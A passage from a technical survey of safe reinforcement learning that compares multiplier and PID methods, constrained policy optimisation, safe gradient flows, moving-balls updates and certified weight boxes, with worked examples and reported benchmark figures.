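Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier λ as a controller. The standard rule is integral control, in which λ depends on the violation accumulated so far. They add a proportional term, which responds to the present violation, and a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising and can therefore act before the cost reaches the limit. Combining the three terms gives PID control, a standard engineering method.

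In the one-parameter example, a proportional term of strength 1 changes the equation to ẍ + 2ẋ + x = 0. The oscillation disappears, and the lowest score is about 0.63. A developer can also keep the quadratic penalty and add the multiplier to it, a combination called an augmented Lagrangian. The penalty then limits the dip, and the multiplier slowly removes the remaining shortfall.

| Method in the one-parameter example | Lowest score | Final score |
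|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic penalty of strength 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Multiplier, four times slower than θ | 0.26 | 1 |
| Multiplier, same rate as θ | 0.45 | 1 |
| Multiplier, ten times faster than θ | 0.75 | 1 |
| Multiplier with proportional term of strength 1 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Multiplier with quadratic penalty of strength 9 | 0.90 | 1 |

In every version with a multiplier, the score drops below the floor of 1 before it settles there. Keeping the score at or above 1 throughout requires a rule that limits each step before the score crosses the floor, such as the safe gradient flow in the next section.

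Stooke and colleagues tested their controller on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons without touching hazards. Proportional control damped most of the oscillation in cost, and in one task derivative control eliminated the overshoot. Updating the standard multiplier much faster also stopped the oscillation, but λ then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

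Later results for PID control are mixed. *Saute RL* found no significant difference between PID and standard multipliers, even after a lot of tuning. Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 methods on nine simulated tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per task. The PID version and the standard multiplier each ended above the limit in four tasks, though mostly by small amounts. In the PointGoal navigation task, the PID version earned a reward of 6.4, compared with 21.8 for the standard multiplier.

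Their own method, CSPO, ended below the limit in all nine tasks. It adds a correction whenever the cost exceeds the limit. The correction is smaller where a small change in the weights changes the cost a lot, which avoids overshooting. Since the correction is zero until the policy exceeds the limit, it speeds up recovery but doesn't prevent the first violation. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) tested policies that produce actions by gradually removing noise, and also found that an augmented Lagrangian made training steadier and brought the policy within its limit faster.

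*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different controller, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). ADRC estimates how much the cost drifts for reasons other than the multiplier λ, such as noise or changes in the policy, and adjusts λ to cancel the drift. The table gives the share of training in which the cost exceeded the limit in two simulated driving tasks, for two common learning algorithms.

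| Task and algorithm | Standard multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, TRPO | 54.86% | 44.79% | 29.11% |
| CarPush, PPO | 68.45% | 62.36% | 42.23% |
| RacecarGoal, TRPO | 64.31% | 49.33% | 34.03% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 80.87% | 72.30% | 47.08% |

The best reduction across all tests was 74 per cent. The method uses a temporary limit that starts at the policy's current cost and gradually tightens to the real limit, so it deliberately tolerates violations early in training. It still needs tuning. In RacecarGoal with PPO, changing one control setting from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from about 20 to 70 per cent, although the standard multiplier did worse than either, at 84 per cent.

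### Constrained Policy Optimization

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues set out to satisfy the constraint at every update. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), computes a new multiplier each time instead of gradually adjusting the old one. Each update searches for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that are close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the limit.

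The exact version of the update satisfies the constraint. It adds a margin to the estimated cost that grows with the distance between the old and new policies and provably covers the worst possible error in the estimate. If the first policy is within the limit, so is every later one. However, when the discount factor γ is close to 1, the margin is so large that each update hardly changes the policy.

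The practical version drops the margin and caps the distance between the policies at δ. Its proven guarantee is

J_C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's actions change the expected cost relative to the old policy. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the last term is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so in this case the bound rules out nothing.

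The implemented algorithm makes further approximations, replacing the cost with a linear estimate and measuring it from samples. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that a bad step can take the policy over the limit. When no permitted update would bring it back under the limit, the algorithm ignores reward and only reduces cost. Achiam and colleagues also recommend building a safety margin into the cost.

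In their tests, CPO held the cost close to its limit, while a standard multiplier often overshot or undershot it. In one task, the multiplier kept the four-legged robot roughly within its limit until about update 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then rose faster than λ could adjust.

The simpler methods did better in later comparisons. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, found that multiplier methods were generally the safest, ahead of those based on CPO. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, CPO ended above the limit in at least four of the nine tasks.

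### A multiplier compared with an override

*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) compared a multiplier directly with a run-time override. The agents had to balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart, and keep a simulated quadrotor drone hovering in a vertical plane. Each agent chose both an action and how long to hold it before measuring the state again. Longer holds were better because they save communication and computing.

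One agent trained and ran with an override, which predicted the next state and replaced the agent's action with a backup controller's if the predicted tilt exceeded a limit. The limit was 8.6 degrees for the pendulum and 9.6 degrees for the drone. The other agent had no override. Its training penalized predicted tilts beyond the same limit, and a multiplier set the size of the penalty. The researchers trained each agent three times and tested each version in 100 episodes. They measured the share of timesteps at which the actual tilt exceeded the limit.

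| System | Multiplier, best checkpoint | Multiplier, final model | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 7.95% | 43.49% | 0% |
| Cart-pole | 0.00% | 0.26% | 0% |
| Planar quadrotor | 35.40% | 59.35% | 0% |

The best checkpoint is the version with the highest average reward per step. For the pendulum's final model, the standard deviation between training runs was 48.55 percentage points, so one run could be nearly safe and another almost always over the limit. The low cart-pole figures are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because an episode ended as soon as the pole tilted past the 12-degree safety limit. A failed episode therefore contributed very few violating timesteps, and episodes with the final models often ended early.

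The multiplier didn't lead to better performance either. At the best checkpoints, the agent trained with it had holding times 21 to 52 per cent shorter than those of the agent with the override. Haroon and colleagues suggest that an agent with an override can commit to long intervals, while an agent without one has to hedge by choosing short ones.

The researchers say the zeros in the last column hold by construction, because the override replaces every action that fails the prediction. Their proof shows only that the backup controller never increases an overall measure of deviation in a linear approximation of the system, and they note that this alone does not keep the tilt within its limit.

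In a further test on a drone with 12 state components, an agent trained with a multiplier and a different learning algorithm had no violations and matched the agent with the override. That result comes from a single training run, and the proof for the backup controller did not apply to this drone. The reward for the successful agents with an override also included a safety penalty each time the override stepped in. At the best checkpoint, the pendulum agent triggered the override at 0.37 per cent of steps and the planar quadrotor agent at 1.96 per cent. The policy learned from the penalty to stay away from the limit, and the override handled the remaining cases.

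Penalties and multipliers are therefore useful even to a developer who has a filter. Both methods need only runs of the system and a way to score those runs. Belouadah and colleagues note that these methods also scale well to large networks, because each update needs only gradients, which training computes anyway. CPO also needs information about curvature, which takes much more computation.

### Language models with a cost limit

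These methods suit language models because nobody has an equation for how a conversation will develop. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the language model to score well on the reward model.

In 2023, Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which separates helpfulness from harm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives its objective as

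maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d,

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, r is the score from a reward model trained on helpfulness, and c is the score from a cost model trained on harmfulness. Training uses PPO with a multiplier that it adjusts along the way, and an extra term keeps the language model close to its original version.

The limit applies to the average score over all prompts. Suppose the cost model gives harmless answers a score of −0.5 and seriously harmful ones a score of 10, and the limit is 0. A language model that gives a seriously harmful answer to one prompt in 100 has an average score of about −0.4, which is within the limit. It would stay within the limit until almost 5 per cent of its answers were seriously harmful.

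Several later methods change the constraint or how it is enforced. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty, which removes the delay but brings back the problem of choosing the penalty's strength. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its answer. It also describes three other methods. HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on the average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, because a good average can hide a few very harmful answers. SafeDPO (2025) turns the constrained problem into supervised learning, so it needs no reinforcement learning.

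*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested another multiplier algorithm on Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, and scored its answers with reward and cost models of about 7 billion parameters each. Because Pythia-70m is so small, the test is weak evidence of how the algorithm would behave on a large model.

Every version that relies on a learned cost model is affected by that model's mistakes. If the cost model gives a low score to some kind of harmful answer, the measured cost stays within the limit and λ does not rise, however often the language model produces such answers. Training may make them more common, because they can earn reward at no measured cost.

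## Correcting each training step so that the floor is kept

Each multiplier in the previous section raised the score only after it had fallen below its floor. A safety filter acts earlier, checking each action before the system takes it. A developer can filter training in the same way, by treating the weights as the state and each update as the action. The training algorithm proposes an update, and the filter changes it just enough to keep the new weights in their floor region.

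Training is easier to filter than an aircraft's flight in one respect. An aircraft's controls set only its acceleration, so an aircraft at an acceptable altitude can already be descending too fast to stay above its minimum. A training rule sets the change in the weights directly, so weights at the floor can always be kept from falling below it if some small change in them would raise the safety measure. Many optimisers add momentum from earlier steps, so the filter has to correct the step after that momentum has been added.

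### The safe gradient flow

Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, designed such a filter for constrained optimisation in general, treating time as continuous. Let ℓ(θ) be the task loss and H(θ) the safety measure minus its floor. Ordinary training follows −∇ℓ(θ), the direction in which the loss falls fastest. The *safe gradient flow* follows the direction ξ that solves

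minimise ½‖ξ + ∇ℓ(θ)‖² subject to ∇H(θ)·ξ ≥ −αH(θ).

This is the barrier condition from the run-time filters, applied to the weights. Each further floor adds another constraint of the same form.

Allibhoy and Cortés prove that weights that start inside the floor region stay inside it under this rule. Weights that start slightly outside converge to the region, and their shortfall shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt). The loss never rises inside the region. The weights stop only at critical points, where no small change that respects the floor would reduce the loss to first order. A critical point may not be the best setting overall.

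The proof requires the gradients of ℓ and H to be locally Lipschitz. It also requires that at every point on the edge of the region, moving in some direction raises every measure that is exactly at its floor. With a single floor, this means that ∇H is not zero there, as in Nagumo's test. With several, it also rules out floors that leave no room between them, such as a pair that requires a quantity to be at least 1 and at most 1.

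In the one-parameter example, the score s starts at 2, the floor is 1, and training on the task lowers the score. Ordinary training lowers it at the rate s, and the barrier condition limits this rate to α(s − 1). With α = 3, the limit takes effect when the score reaches 1.5, after about 0.29 time units. One time unit later, the score is about 1.025, and it continues to approach 1 without ever crossing it.

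The filter's correction also uses a kind of multiplier, the u in the direction ξ = −∇ℓ + u∇H. It is the smallest correction strength that satisfies the barrier condition. In the example, u is 0 at a score of 1.5, 0.6 at 1.2 and exactly 1 at the floor, which is the strength needed to hold the score there. The ordinary multiplier was still 0 when the score reached the floor, but u depends only on the current weights, so it has no lag.

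Allibhoy and Cortés compared six methods on a problem with two variables and two constraints. The quadratic penalty method left the permitted region and never reached the best permitted point. The multiplier method also left the region but reached that point. The logarithmic barrier method, which makes the loss infinite at the region's edge, stayed inside but stopped short of the point. The safe gradient flow and two projection methods stayed inside and reached it. However, one projection method changes direction abruptly at the edge, and the other can break down when the region is not convex.

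### Why finite steps can cross the floor

Real training moves in steps. Suppose that the floor is 1, the score is 1.2, α is 3 and the step size η is 0.5. The barrier condition allows the score to fall at a rate of 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. At that rate, a step of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.3, to 0.9, which is below the floor. The next step raises it to 1.05. Each step multiplies the distance from the floor by 1 − ηα = −0.5, so the score alternates between being above and below the floor. In this example, keeping ηα at or below 1 prevents the score from crossing the floor.

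The barrier condition is not enough to keep the floor if the floor region has a curved edge. For example, with two weights, a score of 2 − θ₁² − θ₂² and a floor of 1, the floor region is a disc of radius 1. At the point (1, 0) the score is exactly 1, and the barrier condition permits movement in the direction (0, 1), tangent to the edge. A step of length 0.1 ends at (1, 0.1), where the score is 0.99. Any step in that direction violates the floor, though a shorter one violates it by less.

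In preliminary tests, Allibhoy and Cortés found that a larger α reduced the range of usable step sizes. They left the theory of suitable step sizes to later work.

### The moving-balls update

Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025), in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use an update that allows for curvature. "Anytime" means that a developer can stop training after any update and have a policy that meets the constraint. The update is a special case of the moving balls algorithm, which Auslender, Shefi and Teboulle published in 2010. From the current weights θ, it moves to the point y that solves

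minimise ∇ℓ(θ)·(y − θ) + ‖y − θ‖²/(2η)

subject to ∇H(θ)·(y − θ) − ‖y − θ‖²/(2η) ≥ −αηH(θ).

Without the constraint, the solution is the ordinary gradient step, θ − η∇ℓ(θ). The constraint confines y to a ball with centre θ + η∇H(θ) and radius η√(‖∇H(θ)‖² + 2αH(θ)). If the ordinary step lands inside the ball, it is used unchanged; otherwise, the update moves to the point of the ball nearest to that step.

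In the disc example with η = 0.1, the ball for the point (1, 0) has centre (0.8, 0) and radius 0.2. It lies inside the disc and touches the edge only at (1, 0). If the ordinary step would go to (1, 0.1), the corrected step goes to about (0.979, 0.089) instead, where the score is 1.03.

The proof that a small enough step keeps the floor is short. Suppose that the gradient of H has Lipschitz constant L. A standard result then says that H cannot fall much faster than its slope at θ predicts:

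H(y) ≥ H(θ) + ∇H(θ)·(y − θ) − (L/2)‖y − θ‖².

If η is at most 1/L, then L/2 is at most 1/(2η). Replacing L/2 with 1/(2η) can only lower the right-hand side, and the update's constraint bounds the result:

H(y) ≥ H(θ) + ∇H(θ)·(y − θ) − ‖y − θ‖²/(2η) ≥ (1 − αη)H(θ).

If H(θ) ≥ 0 and αη ≤ 1, the last expression is at least zero, so the new weights also meet the floor. The same argument applies to every later update.

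### Which constants the step size depends on

*Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives this result as Lemma 1, with a different L. The lemma as worded requires Lipschitz constants for the loss and the constraint function, which limit how steep these functions are, but the proof requires a limit on how fast their slopes change.

An example with one weight shows that the lemma's wording matters. Let H(θ) = 0.1 cos(10θ). Its slope is never steeper than 1, so the lemma as worded would allow η = 0.9 with α = 1. At θ = 0, H is 0.1 and its slope is zero, so the ball contains every point within about 0.4. If the task loss has a slope of −1/3 there, the ordinary step goes to θ = 0.3, which is inside the ball, so the update leaves it unchanged. But H(0.3) is about −0.099, which breaks the floor. The slope of H can change by up to 10 per unit of distance, so the correct limit is η ≤ 0.1. With η =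 0.1, the update moves to 0.033, where H is still about 0.094.

A later paper by the same researchers, *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025), gives the correct condition, in which L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, and derives a formula for L. It also shows that the moving-balls update is one discrete step of a modified safe gradient flow, whose barrier condition has an extra term that grows with the square of the speed.

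### When the floor has to be estimated

In reinforcement learning, when the floor is a limit on expected cost, the developer has to estimate H and its gradient by running the current policy for N episodes, because neither can be computed from the weights alone. Since the update relies on these estimates, it can keep the floor only with some probability.

How many episodes this takes depends on how much error the step can absorb. If Ĥ is the estimated margin and the update has length b, the tolerable error is

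M = [(1 − αη)Ĥ + ½(1/η − L)b²] / (1 + b).

Mestres and colleagues prove that the next policy satisfies the constraint with probability at least 1 − 2δ if

N ≥ (2φ²/M²) ln(2/δ) and N ≥ (2dψ²/M²) ln(2d/δ).

Here φ is the largest possible total cost of an episode, d is the number of weights, and ψ bounds the size of each component of the gradient estimate in one episode. The first condition covers the error in the constraint value, and the second covers the error in its gradient.

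The number of episodes required can be very large. With a cost of at most 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.98 and episodes of 51 steps, φ is about 32. For M = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the first condition alone requires about 1.1 million episodes per update for a 98 per cent guarantee on the next policy. The second condition requires more, because the number of episodes it needs grows with the number of weights.

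Halving M quadruples the number of episodes required. If the best policy lies exactly at the floor, the margin and the steps shrink towards zero as training approaches that policy, and so M does too. The required number of episodes then grows without limit, so a developer has to stop some distance above the floor.

Since M depends on the estimates, the developer can check the conditions only after running the episodes. If the conditions fail, Mestres and colleagues recommend running more episodes and checking again. Each check has its own chance of error, so a careful developer divides δ among the checks. The chance of error also adds up across updates.

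The method can recover from a small violation. If the estimated margin is slightly negative but M is still positive, the same conditions guarantee, with the same probability, that the next policy is back within its limit.

### The navigation experiment

Mestres and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a target in a 10 by 10 area with five obstacles. One version of the robot could move in any direction and trained for 1,500 updates with 100 episodes each. The other had to steer like a wheeled vehicle and trained for 4,000 updates with 200 episodes each. The table gives averages over five training runs. Returns closer to zero are better, and "within limit" is the share of policies during training whose estimated cost met the constraint.

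| Method | Free-moving robot: return | Within limit | Steered robot: return | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier starting at 0 | −52.99 | 26.68% | −60.54 | 2.17% |
| Multiplier starting at 4 | −55.53 | 85.37% | −60.66 | 83.28% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | −41.33 | 99.88% | −61.52 | 99.72% |
| Moving-balls update | −39.95 | 99.96% | −48.01 | 99.83% |

For the free-moving robot, 99.96 per cent means about three of 7,500 policies exceeded the limit. The steered robot started from random weights, which usually produced an unsafe policy, so some of its violations occurred before the method could act. In a further test, fewer than 0.4 per cent of policies violated the constraint with 10 episodes per update, and none did with 400. Mestres and colleagues suggest that their bounds on the number of episodes may be too cautious for this task.

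The proof does not cover these runs. For this task, the later paper's formula gives an L of more than 1,000, so it can justify only step sizes below 0.001. The experiment used step sizes of 0.5 for the free-moving robot and 0.1 for the steered one. The true L may be much smaller, but nobody has shown that it is.

The constraint was also weak. A parameter β sets how many collisions it allows. Ignoring the discount, a policy that meets the constraint avoids collisions for T steps with a probability of at least 1 − βT. The free-moving robot had β = 0.01 and T = 50, so a policy within the limit could still collide in up to half of its runs. For the steered robot, β was 0.05 and the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. A 99 per cent guarantee over 50 steps would need β = 0.0002.

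### Reusing old episodes

The first version of the method discards its episodes after each update. The later, off-policy version also uses episodes from earlier policies. It multiplies each old episode's result by a weight to correct for the change of policy. The weight is the probability that the new policy would have chosen the same actions, divided by the probability that the old policy would have chosen them.

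This weight is a product with one factor for each step, so it can become extreme. If the new policy is 10 per cent more likely to choose each action in a 51-step episode, the episode gets a weight of about 129. A few such episodes can dominate the estimate. In the proof, every policy must give every action a probability of at least ν, which limits an old episode's weight to 1/ν^(T+1). The required number of episodes can therefore grow exponentially with episode length. Mestres and colleagues derive a tighter limit for old policies whose parameters are close to the current ones.

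In their experiments, they clipped every episode's weight to between 0.8 and 1.2. On a similar navigation task, with 100 new episodes and 100 from the previous policy at each update, the off-policy version needed clearly fewer updates than the original. Without the clipping, the old episodes made little difference. Both the original and the off-policy version achieved better returns than Constrained Policy Optimization.

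The second task was to balance a pole on a cart without hitting a wall, and training ran for 300 rounds of 30 episodes each. The clipped version split each batch in two and made two updates per round. It again achieved the best returns, and the average cost stayed within the limit for every method. However, clipping biases the estimates, and the proof assumes unbiased ones, so the guarantee does not cover the clipped version.

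### Keeping a table of values safe

Many reinforcement-learning algorithms learn a value function Q, which estimates how well the system will do after taking a given action in a given state. The policy picks the action with the highest value. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, ask which value functions produce a safe policy and whether training can change such a function into one that doesn't.

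A Bellman operator is the rule that computes a new target for each value from the immediate reward and the values of the next state. Their version also includes disturbances, such as a push from an opponent, and sets the target to

(1 − γ) min{r, m} + γ min{r + E[V(next state)], S}.

Here r is the reward, m is the present margin above the floor, and V is the best value available in the next state under the worst disturbance. The algorithm separately learns S, a safety value that estimates the worst future margin under the current policy. If an action leads to a state from which the floor cannot be kept, S is negative and caps the action's value, however much reward the action earns.

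A value function is in the safe set if it meets two conditions at every state in the viability kernel. Each action that is certain to keep the system in the kernel must have a value of at least zero under every disturbance. Every other action must have a value of at most −κ under at least one disturbance, where κ is a small positive number. The policy chooses actions by their worst-case value, so it picks one that keeps the system in the kernel.

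Rao and colleagues prove that this set is forward invariant under idealised learning dynamics, in which each value moves continuously towards its target. The argument resembles Nagumo's test, applied to one value at a time. If a safe action's value is zero, its target cannot be negative, because the reward, the margin, the next state's value and S are all at least zero, so the value cannot fall below zero.

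Suppose γ = 0.99, κ = 0.1 and rewards are at most 1. For an unsafe action, if S is at most −0.111, the target is at most 0.01 − 0.11 = −0.1, so the action's value cannot rise above −κ. If a value function is slightly outside the set, its distance from the set shrinks at least as fast as e^(−(1−γ)t).

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, actions and disturbances, and the table has a separate entry for every combination.
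- The estimated targets are correct on average, and the values stay bounded.
- The step sizes shrink towards zero, and those for Q shrink faster than those for S, so that S can keep up with the changing policy.
- S is clearly negative for every unsafe action under its chosen disturbance whenever Q is in or near the safe set.
- The developer multiplies the safety margin by a large enough factor K for S to outweigh any reward.

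The result describes the limit that noisy, discrete updates follow on average. It does not guarantee that each update stays in the safe set. It also applies only once Q is in or near that set, so it doesn't protect a system that starts with an arbitrary table and hasn't yet learned which actions are safe.

Another theorem shows that training converges to the best task performance among safe policies, but it can require a very large K. With γ = 0.99, rewards of up to 1 and a smallest safety value of 0.01 before scaling, the sufficient K is 10,100. Rao and colleagues warn that a large K can make training numerically unstable, and in practice they tune it by trial and error.

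For continuous control tasks, they replaced the tables with neural networks, calling the result JointSAC. They tested it in 11 simulated environments with an opponent that disturbed the system. Each environment had five training runs, with 300 evaluation runs for each. The average cost per evaluation run rounded to 0.00 in seven environments. The highest was 0.03, for a one-legged hopping robot, or about 45 units of cost over 1,500 runs. A separately learned safety filter had an average cost of 0.00 on the same robot but earned about a third of JointSAC's reward. In one of the walking tasks, the filter's cost reached 0.35, compared with 0.01 for JointSAC.

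Rao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks break strict forward invariance. The proof checks each table entry separately, but a network uses the same weights for many states. An update that correctly raises a safe action's value in one state can also raise an unsafe action's value in a similar state, say from −0.1 to 0.1. If the best safe action in that second state has a value of 0.05, the policy now picks the unsafe one.

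## Weight regions and network designs in which every setting meets the floor

A developer can avoid analysing each update by proving, before further training, that every weight setting in some region meets the floor, and then keeping training inside this certified weight region. The floor then holds for any step size, training algorithm or data, including data an attacker has chosen. The moving-balls update, by contrast, needed a suitable step size and a new estimate of the floor every time the weights changed.

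### Locally invariant domains

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, call such a region a *locally invariant domain*. Let φ(θ, x, y) measure how badly a network with weights θ does on input x when the right answer is y. A connected set T that contains the current weights is a locally invariant domain if

E[φ(θ′, x, y)] ≤ δ for every θ′ in T,

where E is the average over the distribution of cases. In the researchers' experiments φ is based on accuracy. If it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, δ = 0.05 corresponds to an accuracy floor of 0.95.

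If the current weights meet the floor, they form such a set on their own, but that set leaves no room to learn. The researchers therefore look for the largest set in which they can prove that every setting meets the floor. They mostly use boxes, which give each weight its own interval. If an update takes a weight outside its interval, the training program moves it back to the nearest end. This clipping, a projection onto the box, makes the box forward invariant under any update rule.

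### Interval bounds by hand

To prove that a whole box meets the floor, the researchers pass intervals through the network instead of single numbers. A network with two weights shows how this works:

h = max(0, w₁x), u = w₂h.

Suppose x is an aircraft's descent speed in tens of metres per second, and u is the upward acceleration the network commands. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the network commands 8 m/s² at 40 m/s. Suppose the command at that speed must be between 5 and 10 m/s².

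Now let w₁ be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and w₂ anything from 1.8 to 2.2. At x = 4, the hidden value h is between 3.6 and 4.4. The command is therefore between 1.8 × 3.6 = 6.48 and 2.2 × 4.4 = 9.68 m/s², so every setting in the box meets the requirement at this speed. A larger box, with w₁ from 0.8 to 1.2 and w₂ from 1.6 to 2.4, gives commands from 5.12 to 11.52 m/s², so some of its settings fail the requirement.

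If an update would set w₁ to 0.7 and w₂ to 1.6, the command would be only 4.48. Clipping changes the weights to 0.9 and 1.8, which give 6.48. Clipping also changes some harmless updates. The setting (1.3, 1.7) would give an acceptable 8.84, but it is outside the box, so clipping changes it to (1.1, 1.8). The acceptable settings form a curved band in which w₁w₂ is between 1.25 and 2.5, and a box can cover only part of it.

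Boxes of equal size can also allow different weight changes. One acceptable box lets w₁ range from 0.75 to 1.06 and w₂ from 1.67 to 2.35. Another lets w₁ range from 0.85 to 1.20 and w₂ from 1.48 to 2.08. Both have an area of about 0.21, but the first suits a new task that needs a larger w₂, and the second one that needs a larger w₁.

For a classifier, the calculation gives an interval for the score of each class. If the lowest possible score of the right class is above the highest possible score of every other class, every setting in the box classifies that case correctly. The share of test cases that pass this check is a lower bound on the test accuracy of every network in the box. Each evaluation takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. The paper's method assumes activation functions that never decrease, such as max(0, x).

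### Searching for a large box

The search maximises the size of the box while requiring the interval bound to meet the floor. As in constrained training, it uses a multiplier that rises when the bound violates the floor. Multipliers often overshoot, which is harmless here because no system runs on the weights during the search and a separate check tests the finished box. Accuracy changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient, so the search uses the probability the network assigns to the right answer, while the final check uses accuracy.

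The largest box is not always the most useful. In one test, the box was still growing after 1,000 search steps, but the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early. The researchers suggest that the search widens the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output and leaves the intervals of influential weights narrow. They therefore save several boxes during the search and move each update to the nearest box, or to the one that gives the lowest loss on the new task.

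When a network learns several tasks in turn, the researchers compute a box for each task and keep only the overlap. The overlap can shrink but never grow, which leaves less room for later tasks. A developer who still has data from the old tasks can instead compute a new box around the current weights, which may restore some room.

### How many test cases a certificate needs

Interval bounds cover every weight setting in the box, but only on the cases tested. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent results is likely to be from its true value, extends the result to new cases from the same distribution. To certify a floor with confidence 1 − β from N cases, the measured share has to satisfy

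measured share ≥ floor + √(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

At 99 per cent confidence, β is 0.01 and the margin is about 0.048 for 1,000 cases and 0.015 for 10,000.

| Floor to certify | Share needed with 1,000 cases | With 10,000 | With 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.948 | 0.915 | 0.905 |
| 0.95 | 0.998 | 0.965 | 0.955 |
| 0.99 | impossible | impossible | 0.995 |

With Hoeffding's inequality, certifying 0.99 takes at least 23,026 cases, even if all pass. An exact binomial calculation needs only 459 if none fails. The inequality is simpler, but it requires many more cases than necessary when failures are rare.

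A single calculation covers all the weights because each test case has only one result, which is whether the bounds prove it correct for the whole box. Once the developer has certified the box, training can use the test cases without weakening the guarantee.

The box must be certified on data that the search did not use, because Hoeffding's inequality requires the box to be fixed before anyone looks at the test cases. The search expands the box for as long as its own cases still pass, so the box depends on those cases. Suppose a developer tries 100 unrelated boxes, each with a true share of 0.95, on 1,000 cases each. The highest observed share will typically be about 0.967. A search that adjusts thousands of intervals has far more opportunities to fit chance patterns in its data.

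Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state that the test cases must be held out from training, but their pseudocode uses the same data set to train the network and to compute its box. A sound procedure needs a separate set of cases for the final check.

Saving several boxes also lowers the confidence that every certificate is correct. If a developer certifies ten boxes at 99 per cent confidence each, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong can be as high as 10 per cent. To keep that chance to at most 1 per cent, each box needs β = 0.001. With 10,000 cases, this raises the share needed to certify 0.95 from 0.965 to 0.969. Reusing the same cases to check successive updates causes a similar problem.

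### Image and text experiments

The researchers divided the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST data set into five pairs and trained a small network on one pair at a time. When the network's input included which pair each image came from, all the methods designed to prevent forgetting worked well. When the network had to classify each image as one of all the digits seen so far, the certified method was competitive with the others and also gave a lower bound on accuracy.

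A separate test with two pairs of digits shows how restrictive a box can be. With an ordinary box, accuracy on the second pair was 0.20. The researchers then used some data from the second task to identify the weights it needed most. They fixed 82.5 per cent of the weights and searched for a box that left the rest room to change. Accuracy rose to 0.73, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 0.18 across 15 runs, depending on how they measured importance. Without data from the second task, the best version reached about 0.39. A developer who knows roughly what the system will have to learn can therefore choose a much better box.

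Training on two digit tasks took about 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training. The box search took 13 of those 43 seconds.

For the harder CIFAR-10 images, the researchers trained a whole ResNet18 network on the first task but then updated only the classifier on top. In the text experiments, language models from five companies turned each text into a list of numbers, and the researchers trained only a single linear layer on these numbers to detect hate speech. They certified a box for that layer on one data set and then adapted the layer to five others. They also adapted a classifier of positive and negative reviews from English to other languages. The certificates often guaranteed that the layer kept much of its original accuracy, and results on the new data were sometimes as good as those of an uncertified baseline. The experiments did not cover changes to the language models'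 own weights, where fine-tuning can remove safety training.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth

Interval arithmetic doesn't account for how numbers depend on one another. Suppose one layer makes two copies of a number a, and the next computes 2a − a. The result is always a, so if a is between 0.8 and 1.2, the result is too. But interval arithmetic treats the copies as unrelated. It combines the lowest value of one with the highest value of the other and gets a range from 0.4 to 1.6, which is three times as wide as the true range. Adding a second block of the same kind makes it nine times as wide.

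In a single linear layer with fixed inputs, each weight enters the calculation only once, so the bounds on each score are exact. In a deep network, uncertainty about an early weight grows as it passes through every later layer. The search therefore makes the early intervals very narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that if the network is deep enough, the early layers can become effectively frozen, so that only the last layers can still learn. Tighter bounding methods take more computation.

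### SafeAdapt: a box for a policy

Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because a policy's actions determine which states it reaches. Certifying a box on the states the old policy visited might guarantee nothing about the states a new policy reaches. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) avoids this by checking every state in which a mistake is possible.

Their method needs a function that labels an action as unsafe if it could lead to an unsafe state at the next step. A state is critical if at least one of its actions is unsafe. The method requires the policy's most probable action to be safe in every critical state.

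Which action is most probable can change abruptly as the weights change, so the box search uses a smooth substitute: the total probability of the safe actions. If M is the largest number of safe actions in any critical state, the total has to exceed

M/(1 + M)

in every critical state. To see why, suppose a state has exactly M safe actions. If their total is above M/(1 + M), at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1 + M). All the unsafe actions together have less than 1/(1 + M), so none of them can be the most probable. A state with fewer safe actions needs a lower threshold, so the same condition is more than enough there.

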